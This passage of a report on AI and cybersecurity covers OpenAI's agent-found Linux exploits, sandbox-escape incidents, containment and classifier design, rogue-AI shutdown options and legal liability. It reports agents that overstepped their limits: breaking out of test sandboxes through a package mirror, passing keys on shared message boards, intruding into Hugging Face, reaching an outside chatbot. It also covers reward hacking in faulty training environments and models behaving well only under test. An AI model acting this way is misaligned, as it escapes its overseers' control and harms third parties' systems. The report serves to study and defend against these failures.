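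One group of agents selected the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of the code. A second group reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them, or 74.7%. Agents turned the most promising into 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 separate flaws after OpenAI grouped the duplicates. The agents also wrote a patch for each one.

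The whole run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits of the same kind in July for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The Indian Express reports that another model had found just over 24 a month before that. The runs may have differed in method and in how much code they covered, but there is no sign yet that the flaws are running out.

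Like Copy Fail, all 948 are privilege exploits, which help only an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. OpenAI nevertheless advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched system has full control of it. An agent that finds one employee's password could therefore do much more than that employee's account permits.

OpenAI also ran its agents on a hardened version of Linux with fewer openings for attack. The agents found 21 privilege exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Hardening seems to have greatly reduced the number of flaws without making each one much more expensive to find.

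The company compares its costs with the prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 that competitions have paid for a Linux exploit of this kind, and values its 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. That valuation is generous, because competitions pay such prices for rare exploits and nobody would pay the same for the 948th. But even at $2,000, a tenth of the lower prize, an exploit would be worth more than the average cost of producing one.

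The results are more credible than a model's own reports because OpenAI checked them. In an early run, agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. Outside experts said some of the techniques were new to them, but the totals still come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them.

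### From discovery to repair

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. When OpenAI's scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 privilege flaws in the main version of the kernel. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were being reported and publicly discussed. At that rate, maintainers would need about 155 days to patch all 948.

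That projection is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI was still sending out reports and started with the most serious flaws. Some of the delay also comes from human reviewers, who check each exploit and patch before it goes to the maintainers. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, OpenAI considers automated patch writing essential but says that experts need to guide the revision of AI-written patches, which somebody then has to install on each machine.

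The wider figures also show faster discovery. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws made public between January 2025 and August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

Not all of that increase represents new danger. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* explains that automated procedures for assigning public identifiers can inflate the count. Google cites about 5,000 identifiers for the Linux kernel alone, with no zero-day attacks observed on any of them. A more useful measure is the number of vulnerabilities Google rates as high-risk, which rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

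Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws publicly disclosed in 2026. It recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The increase was much steeper for flaws rated high-risk, with 75 exploited in those eight months and 28 in all of 2025, roughly a fourfold rise in the monthly rate.

Google thinks most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. AI tools can help attackers use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as the exploit_agent program did. Zero-day attacks rose only from an average of eight a month to 11. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports a jump to 22 in August, but one month is too little to show a trend.

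Defensive research can help attackers before it helps everyone else. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. Publishing the flaw was still probably better than keeping it secret, because owners couldn't repair a flaw they didn't know about and attackers might have found it anyway. But any owner who took longer than four days to repair it was exposed to attackers who now knew about it.

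How long owners take to repair a flaw depends heavily on the kind of machine. A cloud company controls its own servers and can repair them without waiting for customers. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* reports that large cloud companies routinely fix flaws found by AI without requesting a public identifier, so attackers have no announcement to study. A company that sells routers or pump controllers has to tell the owners about a flaw, and attackers can read the same notice.

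Suppose, for illustration, that operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines in every period of *h* days. The share still vulnerable after *t* days is:

(1/2)^(t/h)

If the number of vulnerable servers in a cloud service halves every day, about 6% are still vulnerable after four days. If the number of vulnerable industrial controllers halves every year, more than 99% are still vulnerable after four days and 84% after three months. Operators may have good reasons to wait, since patching a controller can mean stopping the process it runs, and a bad patch can do as much harm as an attack. Some old devices will never be patched because the manufacturer no longer makes patches for them.

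Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cheap attacks favour attackers. Skilled labour used to be too scarce for anyone to design an attack for each small target. An attacker with AI agents can try thousands of targets and profit even if most attempts fail, while a defender has to protect every target. Zhuo and colleagues propose developing attacking agents inside audited ranges and using what those agents learn to train agents that only defend.

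The argument about cost is convincing, and the campaign against more than 1,200 websites supports it, but the remedy does less for the machines that most need help. OpenAI's work suggests that defenders with enough money can already find flaws faster than people can repair them, and more skilled attacking agents would add to the repairs needed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a more useful approach. AI systems search for variants of known flaws and filter out likely false alarms, then pass the best evidence to engineers.

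Defenders have an important long-run advantage because a flaw that everyone has patched is useless to attackers. If AI systems check new code before release, the number of flaws could eventually fall. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* appears alongside news that a recent version of the kernel is "much healthier" thanks to AI, though it has also grown to nearly 42 million lines. AI's skill at finding flaws may well eventually favour defenders of well-run cloud software, but it favours attackers when nobody patches a controller, because each new flaw remains usable for as long as the device is in use.

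### Why physical damage has been rare

Attackers have been able to reach industrial equipment for many years but have seldom broken it. The best-known exception is Stuxnet, a program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary fraud, spying or ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery.

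Sending an instruction to a controller can be easy, but knowing which instruction will break the machine usually takes years of experience in the industry. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration used the controls to flood the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. This destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In contrast, ZionSiphon, a program intended to sabotage Israeli water treatment, deleted itself because of a programming error, and the part meant to alter the water supply was unfinished.

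AI could supply some of that knowledge. In an attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker using Claude was looking for data to steal. Claude identified the gateway to the industrial system as a valuable target, and the attacker told it to attack. The attempt failed because the utility had good passwords, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway. CSET had forecast that machine-learning models of industrial processes would help skilled attackers and do little for unskilled ones. The Monterrey case suggests that language models can also help less specialised attackers, at least to recognise a target, though damaging a waterworks takes far more knowledge than that.

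The variety of industrial software has also protected plants, because an attack designed for one may not work at another. Dialectica, a consultancy, says that an attacker faces about half a dozen operating systems in offices but closer to 150,000 kinds of software in industrial equipment. It argues that this protection weakens when a model can study unfamiliar software with little effort. That seems likely, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and hardware, which is some evidence for it. But an agent that had learned to attack one plant would still have to study the next, and each new attempt could be noticed.

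Segmentation, dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another, depends less than some other defenses on skilled attackers being scarce. An AI agent may search longer than a person would for a way across, but it can't use a connection that doesn't exist. However, many plants have connections that their owners have forgotten or left exposed. Since at least March 2026, a group that American agencies believe is linked to Iran has reached controllers in water systems, energy facilities and government buildings without exploiting any flaw. The group copied project files and changed what operators saw on their screens. An unskilled agent could reach an unprotected controller just as well.

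The ability to run equipment by hand is probably the protection that AI's skill at cyberattack weakens least, because software cannot stop an engineer from closing a breaker at a substation. It worked in Ukraine because the power companies had staff who knew how. Plants could lose this ability over time if they use AI to make up for a shortage of skilled workers, which is one of the aims Rockwell Automation gives for its refrigeration system. Military teams practise working without their normal systems at Locked Shields, an exercise in Tallinn. According to SANS, the exercise's main lesson is how to keep critical infrastructure running through a successful attack.

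Even a plant with all these protections may have to shut down. Colonial Pipeline's owners shut it down after an attack on their business computers, and an agent that can take over a company network could cause the same kind of shutdown without any pipeline expertise. Models are much closer to being able to carry out such attacks than to being able to destroy machinery. The attacks would probably cause days of disruption rather than lasting damage, but a few days without medical records or running water can still kill people.

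## Technical ways to limit what an AI system can reach

Several people can keep an AI agent away from other people's machines. The developer can restrict the agent's environment, train the model to stay within its task, and choose who gets to use it. The owner of a machine, such as a water pump, can make it hard to reach. If these measures fail, somebody can still try to switch the agent off. Many of these controls were tested hard in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had to rebuild their testing environments after agents entered real systems.

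### Cutting the connection

The simplest limit is to run the agent on a computer with no connection to any other. This works however skilled the agent is, but it is expensive. The model usually runs in a data centre and exchanges text with the sandbox, so fully disconnecting the agent means putting the model and its specialised processors inside the isolated system. People also have to carry in every file the agent needs.

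Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a sandbox with no internet access. The only outside link goes to the model, and the keys for that link stay outside the sandbox. Testers must also verify the configuration before every test. This is probably the most important requirement, because the sandbox in Anthropic's own July cases was supposed to be offline and wasn't. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself.

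The company also searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. These results are fairly reassuring about the software, but less so about how people set it up. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out that Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

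### Why a package download is a way out

Agents that write software need packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers publish in public registries. OpenAI gave its test agents no direct connection to the internet. They requested packages from a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from the internet and passes them on. An agent may be able to exploit a flaw in a mirror to make it fetch something other than a package, and agents can pass messages to each other through a mirror that stores files. OpenAI's agents did both with their mirror, Artifactory.

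OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory mirror online early on 6 July, with the known flaws blocked and tighter rules on what agents could request. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, but agents succeeded early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild.

In its August 2026 plan, OpenAI assumes that an agent may compromise any single service. The company no longer lets high-risk agents reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that provides stored copies of web content for particular tasks. These agents run inside virtual machines, with one set of network rules at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact.

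The independence of these layers matters more than their number. Suppose that each of three barriers has a 1% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

A single mistake, such as using the same administrator password everywhere, could also open all three barriers. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the chance of an escape rises to about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth barrier with the same password would hardly lower it.

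Some evidence already suggests that the new arrangements can fail. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on domain names and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI may not have finished its changes by then. It stopped the run, and the query was much less serious than the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Tight limits on outbound network access can also make an agent's task impossible, for example by blocking a package it needs to download. Impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for forbidden routes, so Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution before they run it. That is feasible for a test but much harder for ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance which packages or websites a job will need. If an operator approves too few addresses, the agent will keep failing, but a long list will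 probably include a service that can pass requests on to other addresses.

### Credentials and separation between agents

A narrow credential gives access to one service for one purpose, and a short-lived credential soon expires. An agent can still find such credentials, but it can do less with them. The agent that attacked Perplexity got into another company with an old key that nobody had cancelled. If the key had been set to expire within a month, it would probably have stopped working by then.

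How short a key's lifetime needs to be depends on the speed of the attack. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so keys that changed once a day might have stayed valid throughout. On 9 July, the agents also obtained access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year. With short-lived keys, however, every service has to keep issuing and checking new ones, and a long job fails if its key expires partway through.

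Narrow credentials also fail when the software that checks them has a flaw. In June, OpenAI's agents used such a flaw to gain administrator rights from an ordinary shared login. Fixing this requires a patch, however carefully the operator has limited the login.

Separating agents limits how far a single discovery spreads. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because one could post a key where the others would find it. OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new research jobs when it rebuilt Artifactory, but by the afternoon of 8 July agents had a message board running on the new server. Any service that several agents can write to may serve as a message board, so effective separation requires giving each group its own copy. This costs money and prevents useful cooperation. OpenAI still wants its agents to work together, but it plans to train them to resist messages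 from unverified channels.

### Stopping an agent in time

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

The record of 19 July suggests that such a rule would have helped. The alert came at 12:03, agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause within the hour would have come before the secrets were read out. It would still be slow for an agent in a hurry. At the peak rate of the agent that attacked Perplexity, an hour allows:

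(48,000 ÷ 13) × 60 ≈ 222,000 requests

Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if a model is aggressively probing the limits of a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version during training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it could learn to avoid being caught. The company has not published how often the classifier misses such cases.

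These controls took staff away from other work. In a security drive that began in April, before the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside organisations.

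### Training a model to stay in scope

An agent that doesn't try to leave its task doesn't test the barriers around it. Anthropic studied what makes agents try by training an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

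This is better evidence than a search through old training records, because Anthropic changed the training and saw the behaviour change. But another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment shows what the model would attempt, not what would have worked on real machines. Ordinary training also contains far fewer faulty environments than this model's training did.

Removing faulty training environments is slow. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to broken tasks. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the faults it missed contributed to the summer's incidents. It also acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking challenge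 that is set up incorrectly and has no permitted solution, to test whether a model will accept failure. A model that recognises the challenge as a test may behave well only during it.

The wording of an agent's instructions also matters. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access. A model wrongly told that it is offline has a reason to doubt evidence to the contrary, and in Anthropic's cases such models may have explained away signs that websites were real. The change is easy to make, but AISI found that Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets despite explicit limits.

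A developer could instead try to remove a model's skill at cyberattack, for example by leaving material about attacks out of the training data. If that worked, the inability argument would apply again and the model's intent would hardly matter. But defenders need the same skill. A model without it would be a worse programmer and could not have done OpenAI's work on Linux.

### Classifiers, and why tests switch them off

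A cyber classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs, whereas refusals come from the main model itself. Anthropic's classifiers run while the model works and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the work its agents did on ExploitGym as unsafe.

Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, and attacks are a small share of what customers ask for. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are attacks. Many of the harmless ones will come from security staff, whose work looks most like an attack. A developer can loosen the classifier to block fewer harmless requests, but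 then it lets more attacks through.

A classifier also has to be running to block anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The same lapse could happen with cyber classifiers.

Developers deliberately switch these safeguards off when they test how dangerous a model could be. A classifier might lower the model's score by blocking its work, and someone who stole the model could run it without the classifier. The agent therefore has one fewer restraint while its task is to hack as well as it can. Anthropic adds that such tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Its new classifier is a partial solution because it can allow hacking inside the sandbox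 and block only attempts to leave.

### Choosing who gets access

A developer can also limit its most capable model to users it has checked. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners in critical industries, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. It has since offered Claude Fable 5, which has cyber safeguards, to general customers and Mythos 5, without those safeguards, to selected partners.

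OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it on 3 September 2026, with paying customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability. OpenAI set these limits because Astra was rated "Critical" for its ability to attack well-protected systems.

Staged access gives defenders a head start, and a developer that knows its users can question them or cut them off. One complaint is that vetting favours large firms. A bank has a security department that can fill in the forms and sign the contract, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not, and a small water utility probably has nobody who could use the model. The complaint seems strongest for the volunteer, whose repairs would protect many other people. The utility would gain more if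 its suppliers had access and sent it the patches.

Vetting checks users' motives but does little to prevent accidents. AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, yet Mythos 5 still attacked real programmers during AISI's tests. Anthropic says it is also preparing security practices for its Mythos 5 partners. One developer's restraint achieves less when another developer soon has a similar model, and GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks within weeks.

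### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the main gap in these safeguards, because their developers can no longer enforce classifiers, monitoring or bans after release. Refusal training remains in the model, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this hardly affected the results.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far two leading open-weight models were behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

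| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on those tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the simulated company network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on that network | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Cost per reliably solved task | $6.12 | $0.28 |
| Cost with the closest closed model | $15.17 | $12.50 |

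AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The newer range fits DeepSeek V4-Pro's single-skill results better than its performance on the network, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best attackers even when new.

AISI's other estimates show roughly what such a lag means. If the length of the attack tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks this long, as a share of the best model's:

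(1/2)^(4/4.7) ≈ 55%

(1/2)^(7/4.7) ≈ 36%

Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders months of extra time. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that particular jump. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model that AISI and CAISI had tested, was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser.

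Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending data to anyone, and let a volunteer who failed a developer's vetting use one to check their own code. But a criminal who runs an open-weight model controls the sandbox, the credentials and the logs, so the only limits that still work are those around the target.

### What the owners of pumps and power stations can do

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators who want to use AI in industrial plants. The lead author was the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The main technical recommendation is that the plant's network should send readings out to the AI system, which should have no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI system can then read or falsify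 its advice but can't use it as a permanent route to the controllers.

An AI system that cannot send commands to a plant's equipment can only advise, so a plant that strictly blocks such commands gives up some of the savings from automatic control. Rockwell's refrigeration system needs direct control because it adjusts equipment in real time. The agencies want operators to limit this kind of control unless a person is involved. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

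Human oversight of an AI system offers weaker protection if the person overseeing it has forgotten how the plant works. CISA and its partners expect heavy use of AI to erode manual skills, and they suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other instruments and their own senses. They also suggest that operators decide beforehand what level of poor performance by an AI system should return the plant to ordinary automation or manual control. Some new industrial devices have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so the agencies advise buyers to ask for a way to turn the AI off.

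For attacks from outside, CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart published further guidance in July on disconnecting a plant in a crisis. Under the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2026), an operator identifies the few systems its service can't run without and the customers who depend on it most, such as the armed forces. It then maps every connection to those systems, builds points where staff can cut the connections, and tests the plan. SecurityWeek reports that the goal is to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or even months. If isolation fails, staff should be able to replace damaged parts or run the plant by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* adds that operators should work through the plan with their suppliers.

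A tested plan of this kind might have given Colonial Pipeline an alternative to shutting down when ransomware hit its business computers. Such a plan works against both human attackers and AI agents, and it doesn't depend on any developer's good behaviour. The operator has to pay for spare parts, extra staff and drills that interrupt normal work. The advice on AI is voluntary, and the poorest utilities are the least likely to follow it.

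### Pausing

When a developer no longer trusts its controls, it can stop running the agents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, and that OpenAI paused some of its own for two weeks in August. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of the work, but a person still had to review some high-risk training environments.

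In September, after the agent reached the outside chatbot, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier attempts by agents to get into government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. By mid-October an unreleased OpenAI model was using tools on isolated machines to search Linux for flaws, so the pause either ended within about three weeks or allowed exceptions.

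Pausing tool use is very effective while it lasts, because a model without tools can only write text. It also stops nearly everything that makes an agent useful, so a company under commercial pressure will want to keep any pause short. A developer can pause only the agents it runs itself, not a stolen copy, a competitor's model or an open-weight model on a criminal's server.

### Shutting down the internet

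In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers the extreme case in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens humanity. He examines three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and finds none of them reliable.

One is to set off nuclear weapons in space, which would damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take:

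(150,000,000 × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Buildings weaken the pulse, so data centres might survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Governments could also try to shut down the internet. A government could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but many are outside the United States. It could disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root of that system have their headquarters in the United States, but most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need names. People could also physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups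 of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would remain.

Any of these would slow an AI system's spread but leave it on the machines it already occupied. People would then have to remove it without using the internet, while banks, hospitals and public safety services were also trying to operate offline.

The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue system, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, and such software could itself get out of control.

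A government would also have to identify what was attacking it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need. In July 2026, OpenAI had its own agents' records but still took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to work out that they were responsible.

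Vermeer left local measures out of his study, but he suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if the target is known. Preparing for this kind of local shutdown may be more useful. The most capable models need rare, expensive processors, so a stolen copy could run in only a limited number of places. A government could establish in advance where these are and who has the authority to shut them down.

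## Law, liability and agreements on AI access to networks

A developer that contains its AI agents poorly puts other people's machines at risk, and those people usually bear the first losses. The law could make the developer, the tester or the user liable for those losses. Computer-crime statutes are poorly suited to this because legislators wrote them for people who break in intentionally.

### A crime that requires intent

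The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It protects nearly any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. Four of its offences come closest to describing an intrusion by an AI agent.

| What the person does | Fault required for the damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | No damage required | One year, or five in aggravated cases |
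| Knowingly transmits a program or command | Intentional | Ten years |
| Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Reckless | Five years |
| Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be damage and loss | One year |

The five- and ten-year prison terms for causing damage apply only if the offence also causes a listed harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to at least ten computers.

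*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's client alert, suggests that the recklessness offence could reach a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the internet. But recklessness in this offence concerns the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a developer that carelessly lets an agent escape has not obviously intended it to enter anyone's computer. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying private code doesn't count, although the cost of responding to an intrusion counts as a loss.

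In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction in 1991, even though his program spread without further direction from him. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the harm it would do, whereas OpenAI told its agents to hack software inside a test. A prosecutor could cite the Morris case to argue that people remain responsible for software that keeps running without their direction, but would still need to show that OpenAI intended to enter other people's computers.

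Amazon objected to a shopping agent in Perplexity's web browser using customers' accounts on its site, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. In August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. As McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the appeals court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon.

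That ruling depends on how the product worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court left open whether the answer would differ if an agent had more autonomy or the company's servers communicated directly with the website. It made only a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

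An agent that misuses access its user granted may not break this law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Supreme Court's view is that whether a person exceeds authorised access depends on which parts of a system they are entitled to enter. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list may have entered only the parts open to its user.

### When nobody ordered the break-in

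Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent to collect a supplier's prices. The agent finds a password in a public file, logs in to the supplier's server and copies its customer records. The wholesaler wanted only the prices, and the agent's developer had never heard of the supplier.

Criminal law has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through somebody incapable of guilt, such as a small child. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes a model in which the AI system is the "innocent agent" and its programmer or user is the real perpetrator. This model fits the hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites, because he wanted the break-ins, but not the wholesaler, who had no criminal plan.

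Prosecutors would also struggle to treat the developer as an accomplice. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an accomplice must specifically intend to help with a crime, and that somebody must have committed it. If the agent can't commit the crime and the wholesaler didn't, the developer can't have been an accomplice to it.

So perhaps nobody is criminally liable. The supplier could still sue, but a civil claim under the CFAA also requires a violation of the statute, and the CFAA bars claims for the negligent design of software. A negligence claim under state law looks more promising. The supplier would have to show that the wholesaler or the developer failed to take reasonable care. Each could reasonably blame the other, because the developer knows how often its model oversteps and the wholesaler chose the agent's account, tools and network.

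The organisation running a test usually makes the important choices, such as whether the agent has internet access. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, with a risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. Such a record could help a company defend against a claim of recklessness. It might also prevent a few accidents, since somebody would have to explain in writing why an open connection was acceptable.

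OpenAI developed, tested and operated the agents that entered Hugging Face, so a court would not have to divide responsibility between several companies. The main dispute would be over fault. The civil case would therefore be easier than the wholesaler's, but the problem of criminal intent remains.

British law has a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether the criminal law should punish a developer whose negligence or recklessness lets loose an AI system that can do real damage to other people's computers. A recklessness offence would rightly place the fault in the decision to run the agent, rather than attribute a guilty mind to software. Legislators would still have to decide how much risk is reckless, because every developer of a widely used agent knowingly accepts some chance of an intrusion. A rule that punished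 any known risk would ban such agents altogether.

The law of war has the same trouble with decisions that a system makes without human direction. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, which generally means that their act causes harm in one step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) consider a civilian who sets up a group of attacking agents and leaves them to choose their own steps. They argue that neither test fits, so the law treats the civilian like someone who makes weapons rather than someone who uses them. They suggest asking how many of the operative decisions the person had fixed at launch, which current technical governance tools do not record. A log of those decisions would be just as useful to the wholesaler's supplier.

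### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he did not have to prove that an agent intended anything.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details.

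International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be an intrusion into somebody else's database or an agent reaching a website it should not have. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. If the allegation is accurate, the public record of incidents is very incomplete.

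The unfair competition claim covers both alleged deception and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The nuisance claim requires harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the danger to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the known attack on Hugging Face did limited damage to one company, so the state has to rely heavily on other incidents and possible future harm.

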